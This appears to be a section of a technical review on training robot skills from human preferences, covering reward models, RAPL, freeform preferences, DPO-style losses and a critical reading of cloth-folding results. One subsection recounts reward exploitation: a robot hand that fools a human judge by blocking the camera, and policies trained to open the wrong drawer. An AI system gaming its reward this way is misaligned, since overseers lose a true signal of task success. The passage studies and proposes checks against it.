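Ruling out as much as possible can still produce bad questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that the rule sometimes selects uninformative pairs, or two executions that are equally good or bad in the person's eyes. It proposes to maximise information gain instead, which one can write as

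gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | preference) ]

H measures uncertainty in bits, and E averages over the preferences that are still plausible. If two executions are identical, the answer is completely uncertain, so the first term is 1. Knowing the preference would not reduce that uncertainty, so the second term is also 1 and the gain is 0. The gain is largest when different preferences would lead to different, confident answers. Such questions are also easier for people to answer, which is the aim of *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues. The program plans only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general.

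The 2020 work also combines two kinds of feedback, starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. Merker and colleagues build on this by directing the comparisons at features the demonstrations neglected. Their program keeps the estimated weights for features the person taught well, discards those for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten.

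They then tested it on 12 people, who answered questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee. Both the new starting estimate and a sentence telling participants which feature to focus on improved the learned reward. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer, but one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give that feature over the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of these focused questions peaked early and then declined, because the answers contain no information about trade-offs with other features. The researchers chose all four objectives and gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the user study didn't test people's own preferences or the effect of an incorrect list.

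### Uncertain answers and reasons

People give inconsistent answers for different reasons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) simulates two kinds of unreliable teacher. One follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mainly when two executions are nearly equal. The other gives the wrong answer 10% or 15% of the time, however obvious the right answer is.

Careless answers to easy questions do more damage than careless answers to hard ones. Under the training penalty −log σ introduced earlier, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.80 if the two scores differ by 0.2, but 5.01 if they differ by 5. Random errors also reduce the maximum information in each comparison, from 1 bit with no errors to 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%.

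A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct answer. If the user's preferred executions all happened to involve a red mug, the model may learn to favour red mugs. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask for a reason with each choice, such as "avoids collisions", and train the model to focus on the aspects of the execution related to that reason. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions change, and up to twice the trained skill's performance on new tasks. Torne and colleagues have a similar aim and ask for a separate comparison on each axis.

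In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of simulated vehicle paths, with reasons such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". Three people then judged the trained behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. With the learned reward at its lower weight, adding reasons raised the share of favourable judgments from 33.1% to 65.4%. Penalising large or rapidly changing rewards, without using reasons, raised it to 68.3%, and combining the two gave 67.2%. The results at the higher weight show the same pattern. At least in this two-dimensional navigation task, adding the penalty, a simple change to the training, did as much as asking people to explain their preferences.

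### Good-or-bad labels

A good-or-bad label also carries at most one bit, but the expert needs to watch only one execution. If the expert labels short segments instead of whole executions, the labels also identify which part was bad. For example, if a robot grasps the mug well and then swings it too fast, the expert can label the grasp good and the swing bad.

Labels can't show which of two good executions is better. They also depend on each person's standard, since one user may label a fold bad that another would accept. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) handles these differences by sorting users into groups and learning a separate reward for each. The method alternates between assigning users to groups and updating the groups' rewards, and the paper tests it with artificial errors in the labels. Grouping helps when the differences between users are stable, but not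 when one person's standard drifts over an afternoon.

### Practised specialists

The preferences in these studies came mostly from students, people recruited from a university campus, or simulated users. None of the studies reports collecting preferences from a specialist such as a sonographer or a therapist. Jain and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, and the researchers explicitly aimed to learn the preferences of users, not of experts who can demonstrate an ideal path.

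*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) comes closer, because a surgeon worked alongside the trained robot in a live suturing trial. Together they completed 23 of 25 stitches. This figure measures whether the collaboration worked, and is weak evidence of whether the robot handled the thread the way that surgeon prefers. Collecting feedback during the trial would have been difficult because the surgeon had a needle driver in one hand and forceps in the other, so correcting the arm by hand would have meant interrupting the stitch. Comparing recordings after the procedure would be easier.

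### Choosing the feedback and checking the data

The table is a synthesis of the evidence above, not an established protocol.

| What the expert cares about | Feedback to try first |
|---|---|
| The order or shape of a whole motion, such as which fold comes first | Demonstrations |
| One part of a motion that is otherwise fine, such as carrying the cup lower | Physical corrections |
| A fault that needs stopping at once, such as a blade pointing at someone | Takeover, keeping the seconds before it |
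| A trade-off, or a quality the expert recognises but can't demonstrate | Comparisons, with reasons if they are quick to give |
| A minimum standard | Good-or-bad labels on short segments |

Repeating some comparisons is a simple check for contradictory answers. An expert who answers correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will give the same answer to a repeated comparison 82% of the time. Agreement near 50% suggests that the executions are too similar or that the expert has no preference between them. Some contradiction is normal, and the learning method has to allow for it. Jain and colleagues also tested an algorithm that treated every correction as the user's ideal path. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the highest-rated path, it scored 0.45 on the grocery tasks, compared with 0.89 for coactive learning.

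A single operator's habits are harder to spot because they are consistent across demonstrations. If one person gave every demonstration of a low grasp and always approached from the left, the skill may learn that direction as part of the preference. The expert can show whether the direction matters by comparing two low grasps that differ only in the direction of approach.

Data with no unwanted behaviour don't show the reward model where acceptable behaviour ends. Safety precautions can cause this gap, because a robot that filters out dangerous motions never shows them to the expert. Merker and colleagues used simulated executions partly for this reason, citing a 2026 position paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy. They warn that reward models trained on filtered data give overly high scores to behaviour that people would reject. Mehta and Losey create the missing examples by distorting the paths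 that people provide, then train the model to score the distorted versions lower. But the expert may find a distorted path just as acceptable, in which case the model learns to penalise a harmless difference.

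## Learning a reward from the expert and training the skill on it

Once an expert has compared enough executions, researchers usually improve the skill in two stages. They first fit a reward model to the expert's comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, then train the skill by reinforcement learning on the model's scores. The reward model can score any number of rollouts, even though the expert makes a few thousand comparisons at most.

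### One training step in each stage

Suppose an expert prefers a grasp at 20% of a mug's height to one at 80%. A simple reward model could score an execution as r = w × h, where h is the grasp height as a fraction of the mug's height and w is the only adjustable number. If w starts at 0, both grasps score 0, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the penalty −log σ is 0.69.

The model gave the expert's choice a probability of 0.5, which is 0.5 short of certainty. The gradient step multiplies this shortfall by the preferred grasp's height minus the rejected grasp's height, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and adds the result to w. With a step size of 1, w becomes −0.3. The low grasp now scores −0.06 and the high one −0.24, so the predicted probability of the expert's choice rises to 0.545 and the penalty falls to 0.61. A second step on the same answer would be smaller because the shortfall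 is now 0.455. In a real reward model, the same rule updates millions or billions of weights at once.

The second stage changes the skill. Suppose the skill grasps low with probability σ(z), and z starts at 0, so it grasps low half the time. A batch contains one low grasp and one high grasp, and the training program rescales their scores to +1 for the low grasp and −1 for the high one. It multiplies each score by the slope of that rollout's log-probability with respect to z, which is 0.5 for the low grasp and −0.5 for the high one, and averages the two products to get 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, z rises to 0.2 and the chance of a low grasp rises from 50% to 55%.

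Further training steps push the skill's chance of choosing the behavior the expert prefers towards 100%, even if the expert prefers it only slightly. Many methods therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the skill moves away from the reference policy.

### Early work: simulated robots and poor demonstrations

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this procedure up to deep neural networks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per answer. They gave 700 answers for each of eight simulated robotics tasks. In separate tests, about an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours that have no obvious reward formula, such as a backflip. The contractors were not experts, and they judged the clips against the researchers'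 description instead of their own wishes.

Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the skill at the same time, so new comparisons kept coming from the skill's latest behaviour. They also averaged several reward models and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption changes the predicted probability from σ to 0.9σ + 0.05. If someone carelessly rejects an execution that the model scores 5 points higher than the alternative, that answer affects the scores only about a ninth as much as it would without the assumption.

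Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, used feedback earlier in the process, to filter the demonstrations. Their data for a simulated kitchen robot contained 601 expert trajectories and 601 random ones. A simulated human labelled about 120 of these (10%) as structured or noisy. A classifier trained on these labels estimated the probability that each trajectory was good, and that probability became the trajectory's weight in training. One network learned a set of ten-step movements from the weighted data. A second network learned to choose among them using the two-stage procedure, with 300 to 1,000 comparisons for most tasks.

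On five of six tasks, the resulting robot performed as well as a version that had clean demonstrations and the true reward. Without feedback during filtering, it solved none of the six. The experiment shows that a few labels can make a poor dataset usable. However, the labels only separated expert motion from random motion, and the later comparisons favoured whichever segment made more progress towards the goal. The experiment did not include preferences between two good ways of doing the same task, such as opening a microwave.

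Later work brought in preferences about the motion itself. Hussonnois and colleagues train a robot to discover many behaviours and add a learned preference reward to a reward for variety:

r = α · r_preference + r_variety

A larger α gives behaviour that fits the preference better but varies less. Since the right balance may differ between users, they also train a version that takes α as an input, so a user can set α after training without giving more feedback. Their tests cover navigation, not manipulation.

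### RAPL: learning which visual differences matter

Learning a reward directly from camera images takes many answers from a person, because the network must learn which parts of the image matter as well as which executions are better. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* that collecting 200 rankings for one real task took about a day. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses the person's answers only to learn which visual differences matter.

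The person ranks three videos from best to worst, and training treats the second as more similar to the best than the third is. If d₁₂ and d₁₃ are the distances from the best video to the other two, the model assigns this ordering the probability σ(d₁₃ − d₁₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with distances in place of scores. Training adjusts an image encoder, a network that turns each camera frame into a short list of numbers, until the distances agree with the rankings.

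Optimal transport measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames so that the total weighted distance between matched frames is as small as possible. Suppose the robot's video has frames a and b, a preferred video has frames x and y, and each frame carries half the weight. The distances are 0.1 between a and x, 0.2 between b and y, 0.9 between a and y, and 0.8 between b and x. Matching a with x and b with y gives a total of 0.15, while the other pairing gives 0.85, so the method picks the first. The reward for each robot frame is minus its share of the total, here −0.05 for a and −0.10 for b. A rollout therefore scores well if its frames resemble those of the preferred video in the ways that matter to the person.

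Under this formula, the reward should barely depend on speed. A video of the same motion at half speed contains the same mixture of frames, so its distance from the original is close to zero. The method suits preferences visible in a single image, such as where the gripper holds a cup.

In simulation, a rule replaced human judgment and ranked a robot arm's behavior higher when it pushed objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL's reward produced a success rate of about 70%, compared with about 10% or less for a reward learned directly from the same rankings. With only 25 rankings, RAPL reached about 45%.

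Tian and colleagues then tested three tasks on a real arm. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside, hold a bag of chips by its edges instead of squeezing the middle, and pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. For each task, the researchers trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations of mixed behaviour and collected 20 rankings of its rollouts. They used RAPL to learn a reward from these rankings, then used the reward to rank further rollouts, which gave them 200 synthetic rankings. They trained the skill on the synthetic rankings with direct preference optimization, which the next section explains. The user graded the final behaviour as good or bad in 15 arrangements of each task.

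| Share graded good | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Directly learned reward, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Directly learned reward, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 hand-labelled rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The claimed fivefold saving comes from comparing RAPL's 20 rankings with the 100 that the researchers labelled by hand. Both versions average 0.67 over the three tasks, which fits the claim. But with 15 trials per task, a gap of 0.2 is only three rollouts, and the skill trained with RAPL also learned from twice as many rankings, since the synthetic ones need no human labelling. RAPL's advantage over a reward learned directly from the same 20 rankings is larger and appears in all three tasks.

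### Freeform Preference Learning: a separate score for each wish

RAPL still produces a single score. Freeform Preference Learning, the method in which Torne and colleagues collect a separate comparison on each axis, trains one reward model for all the axes by giving it the name of the axis in words along with the video. The model's loss is

L(φ) = −E[ Σ_k log σ( r_φ(preferred on axis k | l_k) − r_φ(rejected on axis k | l_k) ) ]

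where l_k is the text that names axis k and φ is the set of adjustable numbers in the reward model. If rollout A is faster and rollout B is smoother, A counts as preferred in the term for speed and B in the term for smoothness, so the two answers don't conflict. The model is a vision-language model with four billion parameters. It receives the question "What is the score for", followed by the name of the axis, and then frames from the whole rollout.

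The second stage needs no trial-and-error algorithm. The reward model scores every recorded execution on every axis, and the skill learns by behaviour cloning with those scores added to its input:

L(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t, l_1, r_1, …, l_K, r_K) ]

Here r_k is the whole execution's score on axis k. The skill learns what smooth and jerky executions look like and which scores go with each. To use the skill, someone writes the desired scores into the instruction. An instruction to put a cube in a bowl might include a score of 2.0 for the orange bowl, −0.5 for the blue one and −0.3 for the yellow one. The scores are in standard deviations from the average, so 2.0 means behaviour well above the average of the data. The researchers can then record new rollouts, collect new comparisons and train again.

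Torne and colleagues tested this with a version of the VLA π0.5 on four real tasks: setting a table, moving toast to a plate with a spatula, folding shorts in three folds, and putting a cube in one of three bowls. They collected 239 to 325 compared pairs per task. On the toast task, annotators named their own axes and produced 41 different labels. According to the appendix, the axes for the other three tasks were fixed in advance, but another passage describes the shorts labels as freeform. The annotators judged from recordings, and Torne and colleagues do not describe them as specialists or as the robot's users.

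The comparison covers two copying methods and two versions of the ordinary approach, which uses a single "overall quality" score. Plain copying uses only the original demonstrations, while filtered copying also uses successful rollouts. One overall-score version had as many compared pairs as the freeform method. The other had several times more pairs, so that its number of labels matched or approached the freeform method's. Each method had about 20 rollouts per task.

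| Success rate | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Filtered copying | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall score, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall score, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The claimed gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between the freeform method's average of 75% and filtered copying's 37%. It covers only the real tasks, although the abstract mentions the simulated ones in the same sentence. The average gain over the best rival on each task is 30 points. The cube task also favours the freeform method, because a copying skill has no way to learn which bowl the user wants. Without that task, the lead over filtered copying is still large, at 33 points.

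These success rates support the claim that the method produces better executions overall, but they don't separate how often the robot finished the task from how often it finished the task the way the expert preferred. On the table task, the copying skills put the items in the right places but often dropped the plates. The 94% on that task also can't be a share of 20 all-or-nothing trials, so the score presumably gives credit for individual items.

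In one of the two simulated tasks, the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them. The freeform method succeeded in 84% of rollouts. A version with a single overall score and the same number of labels succeeded in 79%, a difference well within the error margins. A third version averaged the axes of the freeform reward into one number and used it to weight the demonstrations during copying. It succeeded in only 18%. On this task, adding scores to the skill's input seems to have mattered more than having several of them.

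The other simulated task tests whether the skill can combine behaviours that nobody demonstrated together. The robot places a nut on one of two pegs. Some left-peg demonstrations were fast and others slow, but all the right-peg demonstrations were slow. When asked for the right peg and high speed, the freeform skill succeeded every time and took 253 time steps on average, faster than any right-peg demonstration. The skill with one overall score and the same number of labels took 392.

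The same freeform skill also reached the left peg on request. The skills with one overall score did too, in at least 96% of rollouts, perhaps because asking for a low score selected the less preferred peg. The advantage of several axes was control over speed as well as the peg. Moving quickly to either peg probably involves much the same motion, so this is an easy combination, and the result may not extend to a gentle version of a fold that the robot has only seen done roughly.

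Having annotators judge each axis separately also saves them time. One pair of videos yields several labels, so each label took a little over half as long as a single overall preference. But someone has to choose the target scores when using the skill, and the axes stay fixed after training.

### Rewards learned from motion instead of judgments

An expert who can demonstrate a motion may not need to judge anything. Adversarial motion priors, a technique from computer graphics, learn a reward from recordings of motion in the desired style. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the recorded motion from the robot's, and the robot earns more reward the harder its motion is to distinguish from the recordings.

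*Manipulate as Human* (Ma, Tian and Gao, 2025) applied this to hammering. People swing a hammer back before striking, whereas a robot that only has to hit the nail tends to go straight to it. The reference data were five video clips, each under a second long, of two people. Software located the hip, elbow, wrist and hand in each frame, and the researchers mapped these to parts of a robot arm.

The discriminator D receives two successive states, s and s′, and training pushes its output towards 1 for human motion and −1 for the robot's. The style reward is

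r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D(s, s′) − 1)²)

An output of 1 therefore gives a reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives 0. The discriminator keeps training on the robot's new motion as the robot improves, so motion that was wrongly scored as expert-like stops getting a high reward.

The total reward is 0.6 times the task reward plus 0.4 times the style reward. The task reward dominates despite these near-even weights because its striking-force term is multiplied by 100,000. A full-force strike adds 60,000 to the total, while style can add at most about 61 over a whole attempt. Style therefore most likely acts as a tie-breaker between motions that hit the nail equally hard, as an execution preference should.

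In ten simulated trials, training with the style reward brought the robot's path much closer to the human's. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths are, was 0.29 with the reward and 1.36 without it. The robot trained with the reward also delivered 69% more impulse in its blow. Only this ratio is informative, because the reported impulse of 4,238 kg·m/s is too large to be plausible, roughly equal to the momentum of a small car at 15 km/h. Ma and colleagues also ran the skill on a real arm, but they show only pictures of the result and report no measurements.

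Hammering is a favourable case because the human style also helps the task. A backswing makes the blow stronger, whereas folding the left trouser leg first does not improve the fold. The discriminator also has no information about which parts of the motion matter to people, so it rewards a person's odd wrist angle as much as the backswing. Nobody was asked whether they liked the robot's hammering, and the two people in the clips showed a style without expressing a preference for it.

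### When the skill exploits the reward

Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case in which a person watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training prevents exploitation of the learned reward, but this would not have helped here because the person's answers were wrong. A second camera angle would have shown that the hand was not holding the object.

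A skill can also exploit a reward while its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores robot videos against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of rollouts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left the share of upper-drawer failures roughly unchanged. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

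The reward model could barely distinguish successes from rollouts that opened the wrong drawer, scoring the success higher only 54% of the time. It had looked reliable because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were rollouts in which little happened, and those are easy to recognise.

The second stage penalizes the skill for leaving the reference policy. The best possible skill under this penalty multiplies each rollout's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β), where r is the rollout's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, any kind of outcome whose average reward exceeds the average for all rollouts becomes more frequent. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and 0.32 for all rollouts.

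If every rollout scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of rollouts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while low-scoring failures would become less common. Wrong-drawer failures would increase even though the reward model ranks them slightly below successes. If training optimizes the reward more strongly, the result depends on which rollouts have the very highest scores. In some of the experiments by Luo and colleagues, those were wrong-drawer rollouts, and the success rate fell.

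The effect also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials per skill, the original skill opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the skill trained on Robometer 24.2%, and the skill trained on true completion 10.0%.

The clearest sign of exploitation is a reward that keeps rising along with an independent measure of the unwanted behaviour. Luo and colleagues also propose a check before training, which involves running the original skill a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes, and comparing the average reward of the unwanted outcome with that of the rollouts it could replace. If the unwanted outcome's average is higher, training will probably make that outcome more common. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In one stacking task, it flagged one of three cube arrangements, and in that arrangement the share of rollouts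 that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

Their remedy, applied in simulation, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started after each rollout, then renders the images again and scores those instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no extra reward. This removed the effect in both simulated tasks, and the drawer skill kept the improvement on the real arm, where it opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful rollouts also nudged the other drawers. Training more gently only slowed the problem down.

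These experiments are about handling the wrong object, but the same arithmetic applies to handling the right object in the wrong way. Suppose an expert wants low grasps and the reward mostly measures progress. If the original skill often drops the mug, high grasps that complete the task score well above average, and training will make them more common along with the low ones. Putting the other objects back wouldn't help, since the robot moved the correct mug. The check before training would still help, with "finished the task with a high grasp" as the unwanted outcome.

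### When one score hides opposed wishes

Torne and colleagues object to using a single scale, and the toast task illustrates why. One rollout might handle the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. With only an overall score, the reward model fits an average that depends on which faults the annotators happened to weigh more.

More answers don't necessarily solve this. With 295 overall comparisons, the toast skill never succeeded, and with 1,492 it succeeded in 10% of rollouts. Little improvement from extra data is one sign of opposed wishes. Another is a reward that rises at the wrong moments. In one table-setting rollout, the overall score jumped near the end, when the robot had not completed any major step, while the separate scores rose at about the time the robot placed the matching items.

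Separate axes are the main remedy, but they postpone the conflict until the robot is used. If the robot can't be both fast and gentle with a particular plate, someone still has to decide which target score to lower. Hussonnois and colleagues let the user set α, but this only trades variety against preference. If "preference" combines speed and care, the user can't adjust them separately with one α.

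### When the reward depends on irrelevant visual cues

The earlier worked example shows how easily a reward model can learn the wrong cue. Suppose the model has a second weight for a lamp that was on during the preferred low grasp and off during the high one. The same gradient step that moves the height weight to −0.3 moves the lamp weight to 0.5. A high grasp with the lamp on now scores 0.26, and a low grasp with it off scores −0.06. The model agrees with the expert's only answer but prefers the wrong grasp when the lamp states are reversed.

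Tian and colleagues looked for this by mapping which parts of the image most affected their encoders. After 150 rankings, the directly learned reward depended heavily on the robot arm and the background. With 300 rankings, it depended slightly more on the objects, but the arm still influenced it strongly. RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects, the point of contact and the goal area.

Such maps are suggestive, but a numerical comparison is better evidence. In a simulated scene with distracting objects, RAPL's reward had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true reward over a rollout, compared with 0.26 for the directly learned reward. For rewards learned from videos of one robot arm and applied to a different arm, the correlations were 0.47 for RAPL and 0.31 for the directly learned reward. Changing the arm is a good test because the preference stays the same while much of the image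 changes.

A laboratory without a second arm could replay the same motion under different lighting or in front of a different background. The score should barely change. If it changes more than that, the reward depends on something the expert never mentioned. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues address the same problem during data collection by asking experts for reasons. Varying the irrelevant details within each set of comparisons also helps, so that the lamp is on for some of the rejected grasps too.

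## Training a skill directly on preferred and rejected demonstrations

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the skill itself so that preferred executions become more probable relative to rejected ones. Tian and colleagues used it for their cup, fork and chips skills. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the two-stage method, which uses both, requires training and running several large networks.

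### From a reward to a loss on the skill

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023. Its derivation starts from the formula in the wrong-drawer calculation above, where the best skill multiplies the reference policy's probability of each execution x by e^(r(x)/β). Dividing by a number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(x) = π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Solving for the reward gives

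r(x) = β log( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) + β log Z

Any skill therefore implies a reward, which is high for executions that the skill makes more probable than the reference policy did. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. If w is the preferred execution and l the rejected one, the training penalty becomes

L = −log σ( β log( π_θ(w) / π_ref(w) ) − β log( π_θ(l) / π_ref(l) ) )

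Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred fold and halved that of the rejected one. The difference inside σ is then log 4, and the skill's implied reward gives the expert's choice a probability of 80%.

Z depends on the situation, so it cancels exactly only if both executions start from the same situation. Two robot demonstrations never start with the cloth lying in exactly the same way, so the cancellation is only approximate. It can be exact for an image model, which can easily produce two pictures from the same written prompt.

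### The loss for diffusion policies

For a diffusion policy, the noise-prediction error stands in for the probabilities in this formula. In *Diffusion-RPO*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive the resulting loss for image models. With constants absorbed into β, it is

L = −log σ( −β · [ (e_θ(w) − e_ref(w)) − (e_θ(l) − e_ref(l)) ] )

Here e_θ is the current skill's error in predicting the noise in an action chunk, and e_ref is the reference policy's error on the same noisy chunk. The loss falls when the error on preferred actions goes down or the error on rejected actions goes up, both relative to the reference policy.

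Suppose the reference policy has an error of 0.05 on both a preferred chunk and a rejected one. At the start of training, the skill is identical to the reference policy, so σ(0) = 0.50 and the penalty is 0.69. After some training, the skill's error is 0.04 on the preferred chunk and 0.06 on the rejected one. The first difference is −0.01 and the second is 0.01, so the term in square brackets is −0.02. With β at 10, the value inside σ is 0.2, which gives σ(0.2) = 0.55 and a penalty of 0.60. If the error had instead risen to 0.06 on the preferred chunk and fallen to 0.04 on the rejected one, the penalty would have risen to 0.80.

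### What RPO, KTO and RKO change

Relative preference optimization (RPO) compares each preferred example with every rejected example in the training batch and gives more weight to pairs that are similar. In the robot version, an image encoder turns the camera images into lists of numbers, and the weight depends on the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If a preferred moment has a similarity of 0.9 to one rejected moment and 0.6 to another, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 with the setting that Moletta and colleagues used. A preferred moment when the trousers lie flat is therefore compared mostly with rejected moments when they also lie flat. This partly makes up for the lack of a shared situation, because the skill learns from different actions in scenes that look alike.

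Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a good-or-bad label for each example. It takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted it to diffusion models. With noise-prediction errors in place of probabilities, training maximises the average of

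σ( q · [ β · (e_ref − e_θ) − Q ] )

where q is 1 for a good example and −1 for a bad one. Q estimates how far the skill has drifted from the reference policy in general and is never negative. A good example therefore counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than this drift. With β at 10 and Q at 0, reducing the error on a good fold from 0.05 to 0.04 raises its value from 0.50 to 0.525.

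Labels that conflict strongly with the skill's current behaviour have much less effect on training under KTO than under DPO. When the value inside σ is −5, the slope of the DPO penalty has a size of 0.99, while the slope of KTO's curve is only 0.007. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues argue that this makes KTO more robust to noisy or contradictory labels. But KTO may also learn little from correct labels that the skill is far from satisfying, because the formula does not distinguish them from wrong ones.

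RKO, which Moletta and colleagues introduced, combines KTO's single labels with RPO's similarity weights. A good example gets extra weight if a bad one resembles it closely. A bad example's weight is the sum of its similarity weights with all the good examples in the batch. Before rescaling, good examples have weights between 1 and 2, while a bad example that resembles none of the good ones can have a weight near 0. The weighting therefore affects bad examples more than good ones.

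Anyone implementing these methods should take the signs in the loss formulas from the image-model papers. As printed in the cloth-folding paper, the KTO and RKO losses fall when the error on preferred actions rises, which would train the skill away from the preferred fold. The trained skills did learn the preferred folds, so this is probably a misprint. The printed DPO and RPO losses move the errors in the right direction, but their gradients grow as the skill learns to separate preferred from rejected actions, whereas the standard loss's gradient shrinks. If the code followed the printed formulas, this could have worsened both methods' results in the study.

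### Folding clothes on real arms

Moletta and colleagues compared the four losses with plain fine-tuning on their nine folding tasks. Folding the trousers takes one robot arm, and folding the other garments takes two. Operators recorded demonstrations by steering the arms with virtual-reality equipment.

The three folds of each garment rotated through three roles. When fold 1 was preferred, fold 2 supplied the rejected demonstrations, and the reference policy learned from 100 demonstrations of fold 3. Each preference-trained skill learned from 60 preferred and 60 rejected demonstrations. Of these, 40 were common to all methods and 20 were takeovers, recorded while an early version of that skill was running.

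Each run earned points for every correct pick and place, and a complete fold in the preferred way scored 1. A pick counted only if the arm lifted the cloth. The table shows the average score over 10 runs for each skill and task, and the last row averages the scores across the nine tasks.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | DPO | RPO | KTO | RKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers 1 | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.790 | 0.860 | 0.910 |
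| Trousers 2 | 0.667 | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.650 | 0.760 |
| Trousers 3 | 0.453 | 0.590 | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| Sleeves 1 | 0.510 | 0.570 | 0.455 | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| Sleeves 2 | 0.563 | 0.350 | 0.685 | 0.660 | 0.695 |
| Sleeves 3 | 0.626 | 0.460 | 0.690 | 0.730 | 0.695 |
| T-shirt 1 | 0.496 | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.595 | 0.605 |
| T-shirt 2 | 0.453 | 0.520 | 0.560 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| T-shirt 3 | 0.593 | 0.520 | 0.440 | 0.695 | 0.660 |
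| Average | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.690 |

Of the preference methods, only RKO beat plain fine-tuning in all nine tasks, although the paper's summary says that preference methods consistently outperform it across all tasks. DPO fell below plain fine-tuning in four tasks, RPO in two and KTO in one, and DPO's average over the nine tasks was also slightly lower. RKO had the highest score in four tasks, KTO in three and RPO in two.

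### How certain the folding results are

With 10 runs per skill, even large differences are uncertain. RKO's biggest lead over plain fine-tuning was on the first trouser fold, where it scored 0.910 with a standard deviation of 0.166, against 0.701 with a standard deviation of 0.377. The lead is 0.209, and its standard error is

√(0.166²/10 + 0.377²/10) ≈ 0.13

A 95% interval for RKO's lead on this fold runs from about −0.07 to 0.49. The interval is approximate because scores cannot exceed 1, but it includes zero, so RKO may be no better here.

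RKO's wins on all nine tasks are stronger evidence. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks were independent, RKO would win all nine about 1 time in 500. The probability is somewhat higher because RKO was picked as the best of four preference methods, and the tasks are not fully independent because they reuse demonstrations. Still, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Moletta and colleagues ran a Bayesian comparison that counted a run as a success if it scored at least 0.75. They estimated an 87% probability that RKO outperforms plain fine-tuning on trousers and a 70.1% probability that it does so on sleeves.

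Even if RKO's lead is real, something other than the contrast with rejected demonstrations may have caused it. Plain fine-tuning did not use the rejected demonstrations, so it learned from half as many examples. It also started from a skill trained on a separate folding task, while the preference methods started from a skill trained on another fold of the same garment. The researchers found that their baseline's starting point gave no significant benefit, but they did not report results for plain fine-tuning from the reference policy. The takeovers also differed between methods, because operators recorded them in response to each skill's failures.

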